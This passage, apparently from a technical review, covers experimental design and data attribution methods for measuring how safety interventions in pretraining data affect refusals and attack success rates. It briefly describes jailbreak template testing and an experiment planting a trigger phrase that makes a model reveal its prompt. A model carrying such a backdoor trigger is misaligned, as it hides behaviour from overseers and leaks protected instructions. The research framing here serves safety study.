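*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used the same eight-run design to test four components of a coding agent, with three runs per configuration. It then added one combination that the researchers expected to do best. The new combination scored 0.911 out of 1, about the same as the best three of the original eight, which scored between 0.917 and 0.921. Two of the components run the same validity check, so they were the most likely to overlap, but the design can only estimate the sum of their interaction and the interaction between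 the other two. That sum is about 0.002, based on the published averages. Most likely neither interaction matters much, though two larger ones with opposite signs could also cancel out.

### Are interactions among safety data small?

There seems to be no published fractional factorial experiment on safety interventions in pretraining data. The existing factorial results are two-by-two comparisons, and most of the variants Minder and colleagues trained change one component of a standard recipe. *SameFact* (2026) uses a full two-by-two design in a safety test, but its factors are the wording of the request and the choice of actions offered to the model.

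The closest work on pretraining data, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026), reanalyzed 512 tiny models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 kinds of text, with loss as the outcome. Including interactions between pairs of text types clearly improved the fit. Scientific papers, court opinions and computer code looked unhelpful on their own but useful in combination with web text. Diminishing returns may explain part of this, since a model gains less from adding text of a kind it already has plenty of. In simulations, about 350 well-chosen mixtures were enough to rank new mixtures as accurately as the original 512, which were drawn at random.

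Fractional designs work best when large interactions are rare. In one of Rocke's examples, which varied five settings of a chemical reactor, 16 runs identified the same five important effects as all 32. Two of these effects were interactions between pairs of settings, and one interaction was larger than the main effect of one of its settings. The 16-run design had resolution V, which was enough here, but at resolution IV those interactions would have shared estimates with other pair interactions.

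Safety data is likely to be a harder case because all the components are meant to lower the same number. Once a model has learned from refusals to decline a request, moral education can't prevent that harmful answer a second time. Xiang Li (2006), in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, found a similar pattern in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, where interactions generally worked against the main effects when those effects were used to lower an outcome. Improvements to language models can overlap too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated that a set of training improvements together reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold, while multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction.

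Maini and colleagues give a reason to expect less overlap: "Rephrasing teaches sensitivity, refusals enforce constraint, and moral education builds understanding." If each component prevents a different kind of failure, their effects could be nearly additive. But the researchers derived the moral education text from the refusal dialogues, so at least those two probably overlap. Some two-by-two comparisons of safety data also suggest large interactions.

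Strong overlap can distort even the main effects in a half design. Suppose ASR is 40% with no components and 20% with one or more. Across all 16 configurations, each component lowers ASR by 2.5 points on average. The eight configurations in the table would give 5 points for each, because each main effect is estimated together with a three-factor interaction. The other half would give zero for every component, because all of its models have at least one component. Analyzing ASR in log-odds instead of percentage points wouldn't help in this case.

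### When eight runs are enough

A half design is a good choice for screening, when the developer wants to find the one or two components with large effects and will test the final recipe separately. It is also safe if one component does nothing, either alone or in combination, because the eight runs are then a full factorial experiment in the other three factors, as Rocke explains. If moral education did nothing, for example, the RF estimate would contain only the interaction between rephrasing and refusals. A main effect near zero doesn't establish that a component also does nothing in combination, as the attention gate showed.

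Researchers can sometimes use knowledge of the subject to tell which interaction is responsible, but not reliably here. A large FM estimate could come from overlap between refusals and moral education, which cover the same topics, or between rephrasing and tags, which both signal to the model that certain text is harmful, or both. Swapping the factors' roles doesn't help, because every resolution IV half of a four-factor design pairs the interactions in the same way.

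The full experiment is much safer than a half design for deciding which components to drop, especially when the runs saved by the half design would be used to repeat it, as the options for 16 runs show.

| Use of 16 runs | Pair interactions | Standard error of a main effect | Degrees of freedom for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight configurations, twice each | Three estimates, each the sum of two | 1.7 points | 8 |
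| All 16 configurations of four factors, once | All six, separately | 1.7 points | 5, if larger interactions are negligible |
| Half of a five-factor design, once | All ten, if larger interactions are negligible | 1.7 points | 0 |

All three options estimate main effects equally precisely. Running eight configurations twice gives the best estimate of run-to-run variation, but a developer can also estimate it by repeating two or three of the 16 configurations. The five-factor option suits a developer who has another component to test, such as documents about well-behaved AI systems, but it also needs a few repeated runs to estimate this variation.

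If the budget is uncertain, the developer can train the eight configurations first and then decide whether to train the other eight. If tags lower ASR by 20 points and every other estimate is below 3 points, more runs are unlikely to change the decision to use tags, and the developer can next compare tags alone with the full recipe. If three components each lower ASR by 6 to 10 points and a pair estimate is about half as large, as in the example, the other eight configurations are worth training before anyone removes a component.

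## Cheaper experiments: branches, small models and shared runs

Few developers can afford sixteen full pretraining runs. They can save compute by sharing the early part of training between configurations, by training smaller models, or by running several experiments inside one model. Each shortcut relies on an assumption that may fail for safety data, and a few extra runs can often show whether it holds.

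### Branches from a shared trunk

In a branched experiment, the developer trains one model (the trunk) part of the way, then continues it separately under each configuration. Suppose twelve models each need to train on 100 billion tokens, and their data recipes differ only in the last 10 billion. Twelve separate runs would use 1,200 billion tokens, while a trunk of 90 billion and twelve branches of 10 billion each would use 210 billion.

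To restart a run properly, the developer needs both the weights and the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to size each adjustment to the weights. Nadkarni and colleagues restart from a saved checkpoint, train on an edited version of the next batch of documents, and compare the result with the checkpoint that the original run reached on the unedited batch. The original run serves as the control, so they don't need to train a separate one.

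Branches work well for testing interventions that a developer would make late anyway, such as adding refusal dialogues during midtraining. They are a poor test of filtering because the trunk has already learned from the harmful documents. They can also miss benefits that depend on starting early, such as those from the reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted throughout pretraining.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* reports the most informative branched experiment on safety data so far. The researchers took a public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on 49 billion tokens, and continued training it in six separate branches. Each branch added 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the checkpoint had already seen. One branch trained on educational web pages. Another trained on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The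 other four each trained on one of four other sources, which were differently filtered web pages, writing about how AI systems should behave, mathematics, and synthetic educational text.

All the branches then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. After that, the web and safety branches were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then trained them further with either DPO on pairs of more and less helpful answers or reinforcement learning that rewarded computing greatest common divisors correctly. Neither method targeted safety, but both made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

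| Further training | Refusals lost, web branch | Refusals lost, safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

A researcher who had stopped after instruction tuning would have concluded that the safety text had no effect. Every branch therefore needs the same full post-training as the final model.

The order of the data mattered too. When the researchers trained two branches on the same web and safety text in opposite orders, refusal rates fell by about 21 points under DPO if the safety text came last and about 36 if it came first. The writing about AI behavior contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model probably wasn't just copying refusal phrases. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak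 difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were, so some of the protection may be a general reluctance to answer.

The effect was also smaller when the branches started later in training. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusals on the 49-billion-token trunk, 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A developer who branches from an early checkpoint to save money could greatly overestimate the text's effect at the end of a long run. Branching from a later checkpoint as well would reveal the drop.

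### Why one trunk is not enough

All six branches came from one pretraining run. The researchers repeated only the post-training with three seeds, so their error bars leave out variation between pretraining runs. They also repeated the main comparison on Pythia 1B, a model from another family, where the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5. This supports the direction of the effect, although the Pythia branches didn't start from equal refusal rates.

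Branches inherit the accidental weaknesses of their trunk. Chang and colleagues looked for the most effective of 91 attack templates against each of their models. The same template was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model but were post-trained separately, and in only 27% of pairs that were pretrained separately on the same recipe. An intervention that happens to counter one trunk's weaknesses may therefore do much less for another.

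Sharing a trunk has a statistical advantage. If a trunk is 3 points less safe than average, its branches probably are too, and the 3 points cancel when the developer compares the branches. But if the intervention works unusually well or badly on that trunk, the comparison doesn't cancel that effect.

The solution is to train at least two trunks with different seeds, run every configuration on both, and calculate each effect within each trunk. Suppose refusal data lowers ASR by 9 points on one trunk and 3 on the other. The average is 6 points, and its standard error is half the difference, or 3 points. Two values give only a rough standard error, but a developer with a single trunk would have reported 9 or 3 without knowing the other was possible. In the twelve-configuration example, two trunks and their branches use 420 billion tokens, still about a third of what separate runs would use.

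### How often small models pick the right data

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, a model a tenth as large takes about a hundredth of the compute.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small models predict the results of larger ones. They trained the models that Chang and colleagues later turned into assistants, using 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that did better at a small size also had the higher average over three runs at 1 billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, using about 2% of the compute.

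The outcome was the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, but how reliably small runs ranked the recipes varied a lot between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, even tiny models gave good rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only rankings clearly better than chance came from partly trained models of the full size. Rankings were most reliable when a benchmark's scores varied little between seeds or differed widely between recipes.

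Replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability a model assigns to the correct answer often helped. On two programming benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, this raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80%. A safety experiment could similarly record the probability of a refusal instead of only counting refusals.

The researchers also tried predicting the large models' scores by fitting curves to results from several small sizes. None of the eight versions led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at one size with the same compute. Unlike ranking at one size, curves could in principle predict crossovers, where a recipe that does worse at small sizes overtakes another at larger ones.

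None of these benchmarks measures safety, so the 80% figure may not hold for safety tests. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, even training one full-size model per recipe put the recipes in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. A single small model per recipe will probably do no better, so it makes sense to use some of the saved compute for repeated runs.

### Learning rates that change the ranking

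Experiments on small models can also give the wrong answer because of their training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular web corpus and on a version with more of the repetition removed. The original corpus gave the better model at one learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, but the version with less repetition gave the better model at a slightly higher rate. Both rates were typical choices. Training every configuration at the same rate may therefore only show which data suits that rate.

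They propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 recipes this way and compared the result with a ranking from larger models, whose settings they had tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

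Δℓ ≈ −η(g<sub>test</sub> · g<sub>train</sub>) + (η²/2)(g<sub>train</sub>ᵀ H g<sub>train</sub>).

Here Δℓ is the change in the loss on some test text, η is the learning rate, the two g's are the gradients of the loss on the test and training text, and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the direction of the training update also helps on the test text. The second depends on curvature and can reverse the ranking of training data when η is larger. At a very low learning rate the first term dominates, and the ranking is much the same at different model sizes.

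This remedy has two drawbacks for safety experiments. A model trained at such a low rate learns so little that post-training probably couldn't turn it into a useful assistant, so its ASR wouldn't be meaningful. A very low rate may also hide the interactions that a factorial experiment is meant to find, because the first term is additive. The gradient from a mixture of refusals and rephrased pages is the weighted sum of their separate gradients, so the two never interact in this one-step approximation. It is probably better to train the small models at two ordinary rates and distrust any effect that changes sign between them.

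### Testing two sizes before trusting one

Experiments on small models may miss safety effects even with good settings. If a model can't write usable instructions for a crime, filtering such instructions out of its training data makes no visible difference. Some effects also grow with scale, as the benefit of early reflections on moral dilemmas apparently did.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, made the same changes to the training data of models with 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The effects generally grew with model size, but the pattern differed between changes. Synthetic mathematics problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters, while a planted trigger phrase that makes a model reveal its prompt worked even in the 179-million-parameter model.

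A developer can check for this by training a few configurations at two sizes, such as 300 million and 1 billion parameters. A useful set is the recipe with no interventions, the full recipe, and versions of the full recipe that each leave out one component in doubt. At a constant number of tokens per parameter, the smaller models add about 9% to the compute needed for the larger ones.

The first comparison is between the full recipe and no interventions, at both model sizes. If the full recipe lowers ASR by 18 points in the larger model but by only 3 in the smaller one, the smaller model is too insensitive to be used for ruling out any component. If the drop is similar at both sizes, the developer can go on to compare the effects of individual components. Suppose removing rephrasing raises ASR by 1 point in the smaller model and 7 in the larger, each with a standard error of 2. The difference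 of 6 points has a standard error of 2.8, so the benefit of rephrasing probably grows with model size, and it would be a mistake to drop rephrasing because of the smaller model's result.

With the run-to-run variation that Chang and colleagues measured, getting a standard error of 2 points takes about six runs of each configuration. A developer who can't do that many runs at the larger size can still look for big discrepancies between the two sizes. Even if the results agree at both sizes, they may differ at a third, much larger one. Small models are therefore more useful for finding components worth keeping than for deciding which to drop.

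### Several experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk's main proposal is to save compute by running many experiments in the same model. They retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments at once. One experiment inserted facts about fictional entities, another inserted answers to benchmark questions, and another inserted the trigger phrase. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. Each had its own outcome, such as how well the model answered questions about the fictional entities.

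Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. The experiments otherwise hardly affected the model. It scored 55.2% on 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to them, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without them.

This method requires the experiments to be independent. Let Y<sub>i</sub>(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

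Y<sub>i</sub>({i}) and Y<sub>i</sub>({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. In other words, adding other experiments to the run must not change the outcome of experiment i. The difference between a run with all the experiments and a run with none then gives the effect of each one on its own outcome.

The condition is stricter than having no interactions. In a factorial experiment, refusals can lower ASR by any amount without biasing the estimate for rephrasing, because runs with and without refusals can be compared. A shared run has no such comparison, so the other experiments must not affect the outcome.

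Filtering, rephrasing, tags and refusals can't meet this condition, because all are meant to lower ASR. In the earlier two-by-two example, a shared run would produce only the 40% ASR with neither rephrasing nor refusals and the 24% with both. Anyone who assumed independence would credit the full 16-point reduction to rephrasing and again to refusals.

Bordt and Pawelczyk themselves advise care when two experiments target similar behaviors. They also expect problems when an experiment changes a large share of the data, as rephrasing did in *Safety Pretraining*.

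Shared runs could still work for safety interventions with separate outcomes. A developer might train one model on data without instructions for making nerve agents or writing malware, then test its knowledge of each subject. Removing one set of instructions would probably have little effect on what the model knows about the other subject.

### Testing for dependence with short branches

Bordt and Pawelczyk check for dependence between experiments before the main run, using short branches. For each experiment, they train an existing checkpoint for a few more steps, replacing about 1% of the data with that experiment's data, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They also train one branch with the data from all the experiments together. The results form a table with a row for each branch and a column for each outcome. Large changes outside an experiment's own column are a sign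 of dependence.

They checked the test on benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points. Training on all the benchmarks at once also raised scores more, on average, than training on each benchmark alone raised that benchmark's score. They found no significant dependence among their ten experiments, though the test didn't suit one of them.

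A developer can adapt the same method to test for interactions between safety interventions by training a branch for every combination and measuring ASR in each. Four on/off interventions need sixteen branches, which at 500 million tokens each use 8 billion tokens in total. Post-training would then take more compute than training the branches. At the figures Chang and colleagues reported for 1-billion-parameter models, sixteen rounds of post-training would still take less compute than one pretraining run of 100 billion tokens.

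A smaller version trains only six branches: one with no intervention, one with each of the four interventions alone, and one with all four. If the four separate reductions in ASR add up to 12 points but the combination lowers it by only 7, the interventions overlap. This version can't show which ones overlap, and interactions with opposite signs could cancel out.

Short branches could also help interpret the eight-run fractional experiment, which gives one shared estimate for two pairs of interventions, rephrasing with refusals and moral education with tags. If the branches show a clear overlap in the first pair and none in the second, the developer has some reason to attribute the shared estimate to the first pair.

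Finding no interaction in the branches is weaker evidence. The trunk has already learned from unfiltered text, and a few hundred million tokens may be too few for an interaction to show. A developer who also skipped the later stages of post-training could miss effects like the one in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, which appeared only with further training.

### Averaging the weights of separate models

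Merging reduces the number of training runs further. The developer trains one branch on each kind of data, then averages the branches' weights to approximate a model trained on a mixture. Four branches are enough to approximate models trained on many different mixtures, and the developer can test each new mixture without another training run.

In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter models on different parts of a collection of research papers and Wikipedia, then merged them. They compared each merged model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, with that of a single model trained on the same parts together. On text from other sources, the correlation between the two perplexities was between 0.95 and 0.99. The researchers estimate that testing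 all 231 pairs of academic fields would take 640 GPU-hours with merging and 2,688 without.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, applied the idea to 1.7-billion-parameter models and seven kinds of data. The ranking of mixtures from merged models had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from 96 models trained on the mixtures themselves. Merging took about 212 billion tokens of compute, while training a small model for each mixture needed 1,344 billion to do as well. Merging was much better at ruling out bad mixtures than at choosing between good ones. Among the best quarter of mixtures the correlation fell to 0.59, and on general language benchmarks it was zero.

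The method assumes that training on two data sets together changes the weights by about the sum of the changes from training on each separately. This is plausible only when the branches share a trunk and stay close to it. Li, Zhao and colleagues kept them close by making half of each branch's data general text. Without the general text, the average correlation in a separate test fell from 0.79 to 0.65. *MergeMix* (2026) uses merging in the same way to choose data for midtraining.

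None of these studies measured refusals or ASR, so merging is not yet a reliable substitute for training on combinations of safety data. It could easily miss interactions between two kinds of text. For example, the reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* lost nearly all their benefit on the constitution questions when the model did not also learn from harmful documents. If one branch learned from the reflections and another from the harmful documents, averaging their weights might not reproduce the effect of learning from both together. A developer who has already trained branches on a few combinations can check this by merging the corresponding single-intervention branches, giving the merged and jointly trained models the same post-training, and comparing their ASRs.

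## Data attribution: estimating contributions from gradients and from many retrained models

The experiments described so far measure the effect of a whole intervention, such as adding refusal dialogues, but they don't show which of more than a million dialogues mattered. Training data attribution tries to estimate how much each document contributed. Some methods calculate a score for every document from a single trained model, while others train many models on random subsets of the data and fit an equation to the results. The scores are not a reliable substitute for experiments. Adding them up over all the refusal dialogues gives an estimate of the whole intervention's effect without another training run, but that estimate is often wrong because of how the scores are calculated.

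### Giving one document slightly more weight

An influence function estimates how an outcome would change if one training document counted slightly more. Normally each of the N documents has a weight of 1/N in the average loss that training minimizes. If document z gets a small extra weight ε, training ends at slightly different parameters:

θ(ε) = argmin<sub>θ</sub> [(1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> L(z<sub>j</sub>, θ) + εL(z, θ)].

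L is the model's loss on a document, and argmin means the parameters that make the expression in brackets as small as possible. The influence of z on an outcome f is the rate at which f changes as ε increases from zero:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient, ∇L(z, θ), is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on z fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which explains the minus sign. H is the curvature of the average loss over the corpus. In a direction with high curvature, even a small move makes the model much worse on other documents, so multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the shift in that direction. The outcome's gradient, ∇f, then converts the shift in parameters into a change in the outcome. A positive score means that more weight on z would raise f.

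The estimate can be close, as a model with one parameter shows. Suppose the training data is ten numbers with a mean of 5, one of which is 14, and the model predicts the same value θ for all of them. With a loss of (θ − x)²/2 for each number x, the best θ is the mean, the curvature is 1, and the influence of x on θ is x − 5. The influence of 14 is therefore 9. Removing it takes away its weight of 1/10, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.9, to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers would give their mean, 4.0.

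Gradient-based methods need an outcome that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't, because it is a count of answers, so researchers use the probability of a particular response instead. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal. That probability was very low even for requests the model refused, presumably because the model usually worded its refusals differently. A document could therefore raise it without making the model safer. Averaging over many complete refusals, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* does, is probably better.

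### Approximations for large models

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10<sup>18</sup> entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. The most common solution for language models is an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the model's layers as independent of each other, and within each layer it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients. H then breaks up into much smaller matrices that a computer can invert. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) note in *IF-GUIDE* that earlier researchers had applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

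The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in pretraining. Safety researchers usually care about the model's behavior after post-training, which minimizes a different loss on different data. An influence score calculated on the base model can therefore miss effects that appear only after post-training, such as the benefit of early reflections in the moral dilemmas of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

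### From one document to a whole intervention

The predicted effect of removing all the refusal dialogues is the sum of their scores multiplied by −1/N. This applies a formula for tiny changes to a large one, which can give the wrong answer even in the one-parameter model. Suppose five of the ten numbers have a mean of 8 and the other five have a mean of 2. The formula predicts that removing the first five will lower θ by 1.5, but θ actually falls by 3, from 5 to 2. In this model, removing a given share of the data makes the prediction too small by that same share. The error is minor for refusal dialogues that make up 2% of the corpus, but it would matter for the rephrased pages in *Safety Pretraining*, which were at least a sixth of the training tokens.

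Diminishing returns cause a larger error. In Minder and colleagues' post-training data, safety conversations beyond a 5% share added little. If refusal dialogues in pretraining behave the same way, then for a model trained on plenty of them, giving any one dialogue slightly more weight changes almost nothing. Every dialogue's score is then close to zero, and so is the sum of the scores, even though removing all of the dialogues could make the model much less safe.

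### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

An influence function predicts the effect of reweighting documents, but developers mostly change their data in other ways. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish three changes: removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing one mixture of data with another. They point out that an estimate of the effect of one change doesn't justify a conclusion about another. In a corpus of fixed size, even a simple filter changes the mixture, because other text replaces what the filter removes.

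Rewriting a document differs even more from reweighting it because rewriting changes the document's gradient. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares the two on the same post-training conversations. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the conversations by their influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They then selected 2.5% of the conversations from either end of the ranking and deleted them, counted them twice, or replaced their answers. Every run used the same data order, and the researchers made the same changes to randomly selected conversations as a control.

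Deleting or doubling the selected conversations had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Replacing the answers in these conversations with abstentions made every model abstain more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer had the opposite effect. Both effects were much larger than those of replacing answers in random conversations.

The researchers repeated the experiment for safety refusals on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows average scores on the five tests that use harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The unmodified model averaged 80.5%.

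| Change to 2.5% of the conversations | Conversations ranked most helpful to refusal | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| Counted twice | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 45.5% | 54.9% |

According to the influence scores, deleting the most helpful conversations should have done more damage than deleting random ones, and counting the most helpful ones twice should have made the model safer. Neither happened, although differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. Rewriting the most helpful conversations as refusals raised the average by 4.4 points, while rewriting random ones had no effect. But the score on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, fell from 51.6% to 25.2% when the most helpful ones were rewritten.

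The ranking therefore identified conversations worth changing, but the scores did not predict what a change would do. A developer shouldn't use the influence of harmful web pages to estimate the benefit of rephrasing them. Scoring the rewritten version too, and subtracting the original's score, may help. When the researchers scored the rewritten answers, the conversations that had ranked as most harmful to abstention scored as helping it. The difference between the two scores is still an estimate for a very small change.

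### Using influence to remove toxicity

Coalson and colleagues tested influence functions on a pretraining corpus by retraining a model from scratch to check the scores. They first trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and scored each document by its average influence on toxic continuations from a standard benchmark. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and trained again.

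Removing the top 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Filtering the corpus with an ordinary toxicity classifier lowered the same model's toxicity by about 39% and slightly improved perplexity. The comparison favors the filter somewhat, because the same classifier judged the models' output.

The researchers blame two features of the document scores. Many documents scored highly because of common tokens, such as punctuation or the word "the", that have nothing to do with toxicity. A single score for a long document also hides a few toxic sentences among harmless ones. Their own method, IF-Guide, makes several changes:

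1. It subtracts each token's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones.
2. It scores tokens instead of documents, and keeps those in the top 1%.
3. It starts with the documents where these tokens are most concentrated, adds the token on either side of each one, and stops at 2% of the corpus.
4. It leaves the selected tokens in the corpus but trains the model to avoid them.

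The last step changes the loss. If T is the set of selected tokens in a document and p<sub>j</sub> is the probability the model assigns to token j, the new loss is

−Σ<sub>j∉T</sub> log p<sub>j</sub> + λ Σ<sub>j∈T</sub> log p<sub>j</sub>.

The first sum is ordinary training, which makes each token more probable. The second has the opposite sign, so it makes the selected tokens less probable. λ sets the strength of this penalty.

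Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and recording the score of the most toxic one. Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, the average of these scores fell to about a fifth to a quarter of its original value. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell by a factor of 7 to 10.

| Method | Toxicity of the worst continuation | Perplexity |
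|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 18.7 |
| Remove documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 0.375 | 18.6 |
| DPO after training | 0.437 | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide clearly produces a less toxic model, but the result doesn't show how much the influence scores contributed. The filter removes text, whereas IF-Guide trains the model not to produce it, so the comparison changes both the selection and the treatment of the data. A fair control would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier that needs little compute. The loss of fluency is also considerable. Perplexity rose by 19% for this model and by 29% for a Llama model of similar size, about as much as when the researchers removed half of the corpus for the smaller model. They expect the loss to shrink with more training data.

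Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on an H100 processor. With the 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts, it takes 7.5 hours. Tokens chosen using this smaller model reduced toxicity in larger models about as well as tokens chosen using the larger models themselves.

### Telling refusals apart from harmful text

Many safety corpora contain both harmful text and refusals of harmful requests, and an attribution method that can't tell them apart is of little use for deciding what to remove. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and having each method rank the examples. In a second version, the harmless data also included safe answers to similar requests, such as refusals.

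The scores in the table measure how well each ranking puts unsafe examples first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less.

| Method | Without refusals in the data | With refusals in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC), 1-billion-parameter Llama | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS, which compares the directions of gradients, same model | 0.695 | 0.481 |
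| Similarity of internal activations, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |

When the data included refusals, every method based on gradients or activations did much worse, while the performance of the best safety classifiers hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods respond strongly to similarities of style, even when the intent is different. In principle, a refusal should have the opposite influence to a harmful answer, since training on it makes such answers less likely. But both kinds of example contain the same kind of request, and this shared text may dominate the gradient.

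The gradient methods also needed a lot of compute. Jiao and colleagues estimate that choosing pretraining data by comparing gradients took 11 times the compute of picking documents at random. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages took 1.07 times the compute of random picking, and the models trained on its choices scored slightly higher. EK-FAC did not scale to the 8-billion-parameter model in their setup, although other researchers have used it on far larger models.

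Attribution did better at tracing facts. When the team replaced names in the supporting documents so that word matching would fail, the gradient methods found more of the relevant documents than a standard search method did. This could help a developer who has filtered out dangerous knowledge find where a model learned a fact that the filtering should have removed.

Attribution methods often disagree, so the choice of method matters a great deal. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, ranked the training data moderately alike. Agreement between methods that use different kinds of information was low and depended on the task. Evidence from a single method that certain documents caused a behavior is therefore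 weak.

### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. Trajectory-based methods instead trace the effect of a document through the recorded training run. If z appears at step s of a run with T steps, removing it from that step changes the loss on some test text by approximately

η<sub>s</sub> ∇ℓ(θ<sub>T</sub>)ᵀ [(I − η<sub>T−1</sub>H<sub>T−1</sub>) ⋯ (I − η<sub>s+1</sub>H<sub>s+1</sub>)] ∇L(z, θ<sub>s</sub>).

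Here η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate at step t, ℓ is the loss on the test text, H<sub>t</sub> is the curvature at step t, and I is the identity matrix. The rightmost term is the update that is lost when z is removed. Each bracket shows how one later step shrinks, enlarges or rotates the resulting difference in the parameters, and the gradient on the left converts the final difference into a change in test loss. This method doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

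The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's update separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the true effects, which they measured by removing one example from one step and repeating the rest of the run. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and true effects.

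| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case. Most of the remaining error came from treating each step's effect as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, which is a problem for pretraining because it combines high learning rates with very long runs. Estimates should be most reliable for text that a model sees near the end of training, such as midtraining data.

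*MAGIC* (2025), a method from Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids most of these approximations. It differentiates through the entire training procedure to calculate the exact derivative of an outcome with respect to the weight of every training example. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect in tests that remove training data. Computing one such derivative, called a metagradient, takes about as much computation as training the model.

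Each outcome needs its own metagradient, where an outcome is one number measured on the trained model, such as the average probability of refusing 500 harmful requests. Over-refusal would be a second outcome. Four outcomes would take about as much compute as four additional training runs. Each metagradient can be used to estimate the effect of removing any set of documents, so a developer who wants to compare hundreds of possible filters on one outcome could save a lot of compute.

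But *MAGIC* extrapolates along a straight line from the recipe the developer trained on, so even with a very accurate slope at that point, its estimates miss diminishing returns. It also differentiates a single training run, so its estimates partly reflect chance features of that run. For questions about the finished assistant, the calculation would have to include post-training as well as pretraining.

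### Datamodels

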